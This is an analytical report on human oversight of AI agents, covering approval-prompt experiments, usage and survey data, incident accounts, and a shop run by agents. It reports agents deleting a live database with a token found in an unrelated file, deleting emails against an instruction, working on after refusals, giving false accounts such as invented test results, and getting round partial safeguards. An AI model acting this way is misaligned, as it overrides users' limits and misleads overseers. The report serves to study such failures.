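| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

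People given fuller information made fewer than half as many unsafe approvals, although bad requests were equally common in every group. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because its 95 percent interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People with the fuller displays also took twice as long per decision and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

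Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's study, so poor information alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but it suggests that frequency or something else in the setting also had a large effect.

One such difference is what people thought their job was. Yan told participants to make decisions as the agent acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Before starting, they answered eight questions about what an agent should do, five of which described an agent doing something the user hadn't requested, so they had good reason to expect overreach. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and the prompts interrupted it. No experiment here has isolated this difference, but it could easily matter as much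 as wording.

Visible signs of trouble help people who are busy with other work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily identified the defect when it made an automatic check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained confident in the result. A dangerous command in an ordinary-looking prompt is like a defect that passes the checks, because the person sees no reason to look more closely.

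A clearer display can also create false confidence. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they read ordinary lists of an agent's steps. A new display that organized the evidence around the task's requirements made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests that the display's green checkmarks may have contributed, since some marked requirements as met when they weren't. A payment screen with a green mark beside "matches the order" could similarly mislead a clerk if the match was wrong.

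The evidence suggests that frequency and wording both contribute substantially to the 46-point gap, but not how much each contributes. An experiment could measure this by giving similar people the same dangerous actions while varying how often the actions occur and how the prompts describe them. Until then, changing the wording is the more practical first step for a company, because it can rewrite its prompts but can't make fraud more common.

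### Trained staff who review payments and claims

Neither study shows how many errors trained staff would catch in an agent's payments or insurance claims. Yan excluded people who work in software and gave the rest a simulated trip. Anthropic's testers reviewed commands during coding work. An accounts clerk knows the suppliers, can open the original documents and may have to answer for a mistake, so could be much better at checking than either group. But a clerk may see only one bad payment in several hundred, a much lower rate than Yan's participants saw.

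Training doesn't seem to remove the difficulty of spotting rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also had this difficulty. Automation bias affects experts too, which suggests that training doesn't remove that problem either.

Some of the closest evidence on trained reviewers of AI's work comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians each worked from a draft that recorded procedures nobody had performed, including fitting a splint. Five removed the false entry, and the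 least experienced one left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to tell us much about the usual detection rate, but the result shows that physicians can catch a conspicuous invention.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food assistance program. AI flags possible errors, and the simulation assumes that staff then correct 80 percent of the real ones. With a lower figure, fewer jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors. The loss is greater when staff fail to correct a flagged error than when the AI misses one, at least in the design that combines AI with ordinary review, because only an unflagged case can still come up in the ordinary checks.

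Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors as one remedy, which would also let a company measure how often its own staff miss errors. The company would need safeguards so that no false invoice gets paid. Planted errors may also improve detection. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on a platform where people label medical images, including test images on which they get immediate feedback. Of the images that needed labels, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of test images showing cancerous cells from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A clerk could likewise rate how likely a payment is to be wrong, and the company could recheck any payment rated above a low threshold.

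Planted invoices give a useful estimate only if there are enough of them. If a clerk catches 30 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent, which is precise enough to rule out a result as poor as that of Anthropic's testers. But if the company plants only one in every hundred invoices, to keep errors almost as rare as they are in practice, the clerk has to review 5,000 invoices to complete the test. Planting one in ten would reduce that to 500, but errors would then be much more common than in practice, and the clerk would probably catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones.

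## How agents are used and supervised at work

Experiments on supervision use tasks that researchers chose, so they can't show how people supervise agents in their own jobs. Usage records from people's actual work show when a person approved an action, refused it or interrupted the agent, but not whether the person read the request first. Anthropic has published detailed records, but they mostly cover programming, so the evidence for other kinds of work comes mainly from interviews and surveys.

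### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic hadn't yet released auto mode, so generally no second model was reviewing the agent's actions either.

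More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

Both increases are possible because programmers can object either by refusing an action or by interrupting the agent. Those who approve each step can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who have switched approvals off can object only by interrupting.

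That switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If experience changed only the share of sessions with approvals off, and not how often people interrupt in each mode, they would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns with approvals on and 21 percent with approvals off to produce the rise from 5 to 9 percent. A difference that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may also watch more closely or take on harder tasks, and Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

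People interrupt agents for several reasons besides catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns. The records don't show how many unwanted actions finished before anyone noticed. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in.

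The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the agent because they distrusted it aren't in this group, which means the rise in automatic approval partly reflects which users stayed.

The agent's questions are another form of supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11 percent of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. More often it offered a choice between approaches (35 percent) or needed test results and other diagnostic information (21 percent). A company can't rely on such questions to prevent a mistaken payment, because the agent may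 be confident when it is wrong and not ask.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

In data Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

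The 97 percent approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If agents overreached in 10 of every 10,000 actions, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them. To judge the reviewers, a company would need to know how many of the approved actions were bad, which the approval rate doesn't show.

People's settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had run the agent in a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad.

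One reason people reject more plans is that they care more about what an agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Plans cover planning decisions, while most permission prompts are about execution.

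A plan also covers many actions at once. Anthropic found that each user message set off about 10 actions on average. If a user had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each of 10 actions, the user would object to at least one 26 percent of the time. Much of the gap between 3 and 39 percent could therefore arise even if people read plans no more carefully than single requests.

Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than safety. A clerk might reject a plan for the disputed invoice because they would rather contact the buyer before the supplier. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 39 percent includes plans that users sent back with comments.

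### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

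Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so the users who chose it may have had safer projects, better backups or more experience. They may also have given their agents longer and riskier jobs, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of auto mode. A randomized trial would balance such differences between the two groups.

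The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. The invented numbers below show how the published percentages could arise even if both modes were equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 95 | 250 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6 | 6 |
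| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harm as a share of all sessions | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or calculate how much of the difference could be chance. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment on 1,053 testers, where the automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Together, the two results make it plausible that auto mode prevents some harm that routine approval lets through, but they don't support the claim that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

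### Why coding records may not describe other work

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits programming, because programmers can often test code by running it and undo a change that fails. Anthropic notes that outputs in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort to check, which may slow the growth of trust in agents there. A customer service agent's reply reaches the customer at once, so a later review can only correct a mistake after the customer has received it.

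Anthropic's February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Finance, customer service and several other fields each made up no more than a few percent.

A model classified each tool call from its context, labeling 73 percent as having a person involved in some way and 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an invoice agent handled each case in six tool calls and the last was always a payment, about 17 percent of its calls would be hard to reverse, roughly twenty times the share in the data. How people supervise the average tool call is therefore a poor guide to how they would supervise payments.

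The 73 percent is uncertain too. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that the model had sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. But a customer may also have staff who review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe them. In the sample, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex, perhaps because people don't have time to approve every step of a long job.

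Coding agents are spreading into office work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent of the sessions that Anthropic studied. Business and finance was among the largest occupational groups after computing.

These users did better when they knew the work. Sessions met Anthropic's strictest test of success 15 percent of the time when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, and 28 to 33 percent of the time when the user appeared to be at intermediate level or above. An accountant who can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules to enforce is rated an expert, even if they have never programmed. However, an accountant who uses an agent to write a reconciliation script can test it on old invoices before relying on it, so even these sessions don't show how people supervise an agent that releases payments.

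### Agents in production in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed other practitioners. Of the 306 survey respondents, 86 described systems in regular use or in a pilot. The most common fields were finance and banking, technology, and corporate services.

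The survey found that 68 percent of the deployed systems ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so 68 percent is about 41 systems. The 95 percent confidence interval is 56 to 79 percent, which accounts only for sampling error.

The survey also found that 74 percent used people to check whether the agent's outputs were correct, though this is only about 23 systems out of 31 answers. Pan and colleagues describe these systems as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52 percent selected a language model that judges outputs. The answers show that human evaluation was the most common method, but not that most systems mainly depended on it. Evaluating outputs is also different from approving actions, since a person may evaluate outputs while the system is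 still in development.

The interviews show why these teams limited their agents' autonomy. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a structured process, which many definitions would class as a workflow. For example, one agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it has discretion only within each task. Its team learns about some errors only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval, whereas a programmer can run a test within minutes.

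Some teams also limited how much their experts had to review. A model scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. An accounts department could do the same by having a clerk review every invoice the model is unsure about and, say, one in fifty of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would notice if the model was confidently wrong about a particular supplier.

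These findings reflect practice in 2025. Many of the teams used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which current models far surpass, so the teams may since have allowed longer runs. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, industry events and an online course on agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams' reasons may stay relevant longer than the percentages, because better models don't remove delays such as the wait for an insurer's decision.

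### How programmers say they handle permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied the people who answer agents' prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Statement about permission requests | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
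| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I refuse to give blanket permission | 22.4% |
| I check more closely if the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |

Most respondents said they pay more attention when the risk is higher. Almost all (98.1 percent) were more willing to allow an action that only reads data, while 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Two-thirds said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

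The interviews show how this caution wears off. One programmer objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", when the point was to work faster. Another was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third described skipping the review three hours before a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. For example, if a clerk has approved a supplier's last 40 invoices, the accounting system shouldn't infer that the clerk wants to stop seeing them.

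Refusing a request also left some doubt about what the agent would do next. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that people need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. A clerk could then refuse a $4,800 payment and also rule out any other payment on that invoice until the buyer replies.

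The survey participants were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and online communities, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more willing to take part. Their answers are also self-reported and not always consistent. For example, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully. One-third admitted to becoming less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

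### Company surveys in 2026

Surveys of companies show more caution than the coding records do. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share who used agents at work rose from 31 to 59 percent in a year. Yet 63 percent rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60 percent said agents couldn't make unapproved changes to systems. Most respondents, 68 percent, preferred a single agent to a team.

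The technology publication VentureBeat has asked several times about a narrower question, whether organizations let certain changes go into live systems based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56 percent of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already did this or were building toward it within a year, down from 75 percent in July.

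The combined figure overstates how freely companies allow such changes. In August, 32 percent allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24 percent were still building toward allowing them. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 percent in July to 42 percent in August.

An earlier survey makes the apparent trend less clear. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June about two-thirds of those surveyed already allowed these changes or were working toward them. The July sample size comes from a summary by Renascence.

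| Month | Enterprises surveyed | Already allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them |
|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | About two-thirds |
| July | 108 | 75% |
| August | 140 | 56% |

The share therefore rose before it fell. Even if all 108 enterprises in July had deployed agents, the 95 percent interval for the 19-point drop from July to August would be about 7 to 31 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop of about 11 points from June to August could be due to chance, and VentureBeat may have calculated the June share on a different base.

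The large change in one month could also come from different respondents, because VentureBeat drew each sample separately from readers and panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53 percent of the August sample, compared with 44 percent in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell within that group, from 88 to 61 percent, so having more of them in the sample doesn't explain the decline.

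But the two samples may have differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that quickly, so it's more likely that VentureBeat reached a different mix of companies. The surveys show that many companies with agents still intended to keep human review in August 2026, but not that companies in general had become more cautious since July.

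### Stated caution and recorded behavior

Most of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely or never let an agent finish a task without a person, while experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in over 40 percent of sessions. These survey and usage findings are compatible, because a programmer can let the agent edit and test code without asking, then read the result and have a colleague review it before it goes into the live system. VentureBeat's question concerns that last review, which Anthropic's approval figures don't measure.

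About 40 percent of the practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 52.3 percent said they checked the result at the end and 50.5 percent said they set limits in advance. An accounts department could similarly let an agent search and draft freely but require a clerk to approve each payment.

The conflict is harder to dismiss when people set a firm limit and then choose settings that may remove it. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program also lets it read or delete any file that program can reach, unless a sandbox prevents it. Someone who would never knowingly give an agent access to sensitive data may already have done so through such a rule. The survey respondents and Claude Code's users are different groups, so the percentages can't show how many people have done this.

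A company's policy can differ from its employees' settings in the same way. Managers may believe that agents can't make unapproved changes, while some staff start their sessions with permission checks turned off. Many managers seem to suspect a problem. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% were dissatisfied with their AI controls, and over half said that their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

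Claims that people read requests carefully are the hardest to check, because a click looks the same whether or not the person read the request. The time before the click gives some indication of whether they did. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the fuller displays typically took more than half a minute to decide. If a company's log shows that its clerk approved most payments within two seconds, the clerk almost certainly wasn't comparing each invoice with its order, even if the policy requires it. A long delay is much weaker evidence of careful reading, since the clerk may have been on the phone.

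## Incidents and trials in real businesses

Usage records show how often people approve or interrupt an agent, but seldom how much a mistake harmed the business. A report on a single incident can trace a mistake from the agent's first wrong step to its effects on customers. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company. The founder and the hosting provider both published accounts, which outsiders can compare.

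### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, which hosts software and databases for other companies. On Friday, April 24, a coding agent was working in PocketOS's test environment, a copy of the system in which mistakes shouldn't affect customers. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

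1. During a routine task, the agent ran into login details that didn't match.
2. Without asking, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data.
3. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume at once.
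5. The volume held the live database. The backups that Railway kept in the same volume disappeared with it.

According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the volume had the same name in the test and live environments, and Crane was watching the screen throughout the nine-second incident. He was a human on the loop, but he had no realistic chance of understanding the command and stopping it in that time.

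On Saturday, the rental companies had customers at their counters but no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped its clients rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent finding out that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

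### Four separate causes

| Cause | What would have prevented or limited the loss | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | The agent reports the mismatch and stops | Cursor, Anthropic, and PocketOS through its instructions |
| The token worked across the whole account | A token that can't delete volumes | Railway, which designed the tokens, and PocketOS, which left this one in a file |
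| The deletion took effect at once | A delay during which PocketOS could undo it | Railway |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A separate copy that PocketOS could restore itself | Railway and PocketOS |

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked why it had done so, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an accusing question. The reply also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git (a program that manages versions of code), but this deletion wasn't a git command. Crane says PocketOS had also set its own safety rules. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the account of the agent's part in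 the incident comes almost entirely from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that PocketOS could have chosen, and admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens mostly restrict which project or environment a token can reach, and PocketOS needed one that could only manage domains. A token for the live environment alone might still have allowed the deletion.

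The missing delay is easier to assess because Railway already had one for deletions made through its website. When a customer deleted a volume there, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

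Crane believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway now also delays deleting backups, and says in a forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that it is separating backups from volumes. Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked Railway for the same help. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume.

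The token may be the most useful detail for an accounts department. An agent with no payment tool can still pay the $4,800 invoice if it can run commands on a computer where somebody once saved the bank's access key. The agent can therefore do more than its list of tools shows, so the company also has to look for passwords and keys it can reach.

### An instruction that dropped out of the context

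Crane concluded that instructions in a system prompt, the standing text a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". An incident two months earlier shows one reason. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The request ended "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

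Yue thinks the harness lost the instruction when it compressed the history, which it had to do because the inbox was so large. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was too small to test what would happen once the context filled up. Yue isn't sure that the compression is the whole explanation, having earlier removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive and possibly missed one.

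An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring Yue's rule. If Yue is right, the rule was no longer in the model's input, so a model that follows instructions more reliably might have made the same mistake.

Even if an instruction not to delete messages stays in the context, it makes deletion less likely but not impossible. If a model follows the instruction 99.9 percent of the time, independently for each message, the chance of at least one unwanted deletion over 500 messages is 39 percent. A rule in the harness or the mail system that blocks every delete request would prevent these deletions even when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

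OpenClaw's security documentation makes this distinction. It calls system prompt instructions "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to tool policies, approvals and sandboxes. According to the same documentation, the agent is allowed by default to run commands on its user's computer without approval prompts.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough and would have made the loss impossible. After the incident, the agent apologized and reported that it had saved the rule to its memory. That may help the rule survive the next compression, but it is still an instruction that the agent can fail to follow.

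### Causes in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes cases like these among 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Only 158 involve confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any effect.

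The researchers attributed each cause to the model, the harness or the user who reviews requests. Many reports have more than one cause, so the counts overlap.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
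| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

Blame is hard to assign from the user-review figures. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups. Prompts might not have prevented the damage in the 80 reports, because participants in the experiments on supervision approved many harmful actions even when they saw a prompt. The researchers also argue that too many prompts lead people to switch them off.

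The most common safeguard failure, in 77 reports, was blocking one way to do something while leaving another open. For example, a harness might block its own file deletion tool but still let the agent delete files with an ordinary computer command. PocketOS's loss involved the same kind of failure, because Railway delayed deletions made on its website but not those made by a program. A company that blocks an agent's payment tool should also check whether the agent could email a payment file or change a scheduled payment.

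Other reports also describe lost instructions like Yue's. Of the 56 reports in which an agent didn't follow instructions, 28 involved an instruction that had dropped out of the agent's context and 38 involved one that it ignored. Some involved both.

Agents rarely alerted anyone when something went wrong. In the reports that record the agent's response, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11 percent. Of the losses whose outcome is known, 40 percent were permanent. These percentages are approximate because they rely on labels that an AI agent applied and the researchers then reviewed. Even so, companies have good reason to check the records themselves and to keep backups that the agent can't access.

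The researchers' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the file system held the changes for the user to reject. This would probably not have helped PocketOS, whose database was on Railway's computers, not the one where the agent was working.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

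The 290 reports don't measure how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions caused no damage. They can't be used to rank products for the same reason. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but if Claude Code had run five times as many sessions as Cursor, it would have had about half as many reports per session.

Somebody also has to notice the harm and think it worth reporting. Journalists are most likely to pick up sudden, visible losses. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes the reported loss of a finished season. An agent that overpaid a supplier by $500 would be unlikely to make the news, and the company might never find out. Public reports also leave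 out most of the safeguards that worked. If PocketOS's token had been unable to delete volumes, Railway would have refused the request and Crane would have had no loss to report.

Much of the news coverage of the PocketOS incident repeats Crane's post, so several stories about it are not several independent sources. Leib's article for ABC News also mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor at one point. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, which draws on such coverage, says only that the agent "reportedly" ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

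A single well-supported case can prove that a failure is possible, and a company can turn it into a test. For example, the company could put a fake token in an unrelated file and check whether the agent uses it. It could also fill a test inbox until the harness has to compress the agent's history, then check whether the agent still waits for permission.

To estimate how often its agent makes errors, a company has to count the agent's successes as well as its failures. If an agent handles 300 invoices without a wrong payment, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for $50 invoices but not for $50,000 ones.

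### A shop with one agent, then several

The organizers of a planned trial can record ordinary days as well as bad ones. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It had tools for taking notes, searching the web and messaging customers, as Willison describes.

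According to The Decoder, the shop lost money over about a month because the agent sold goods below cost and gave discounts. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. A general-purpose model's tendency to be helpful can lose a business money when customers ask for lower prices.

The second phase went better. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as it progressed. By then Claudius was running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had software for keeping customer records, and served additional locations, including New York and London. A new agent called Seymour Cash acted as its manager, and another, Clothius, handled custom merchandise.

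The manager's results were mixed. According to *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved about eight of Claudius's requests for every one it refused. As with people's answers to permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the shop had added a manager mainly because Claudius was too generous, so a manager that usually agreed was at best a weak check. If both agents ran on similar models, they may also have shared an inclination to please customers. The two also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence", which The Decoder mentioned in its headline, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

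Clothius was more successful and had a clearer role. Making merchandise is a separate job whose results people can inspect, whereas the manager had to judge the same requests as Claudius. This fits the experiments in which teams gained most from work that could be divided into independent parts.

The trial can't show how much either agent contributed to the profit, because Anthropic also changed the models, software and locations. Anthropic notes that the two phases were not clearly separated. Isolating the manager's effect would have required a similar shop with the same model and tools but no manager. The customers in the first phase were also employees of an AI company, who may have been keener than most shoppers to test the agent's limits. The Decoder reports that even after the improvements, the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors.

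Andon Labs has since applied the idea outside Anthropic's offices. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses teams of agents in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and subagents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. At a café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's decisions.

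## What the law requires of companies that let agents act

When the agent Luna hired two shop workers, Andon Labs became their employer, because software can't be a party to a contract. Companies are generally responsible for what their agents do, but their specific duties depend heavily on what they use the agents for. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require trained human overseers for an agent that ranks job applicants, but generally not for one that pays a supplier $4,800.

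### Which systems are high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Only specific uses within each area count. In employment, they include selecting applicants and evaluating workers' performance.

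The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't stop a system from being classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, which decides the classification. In one example, a tool that scores and ranks applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or checks a professional licence against an official register is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate people's personal characteristics.

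If one agent extracts details from applications, a second scores them and a third writes the rejections, the guidelines treat the whole team as a single system, so dividing the work this way doesn't exempt a company from the requirements.

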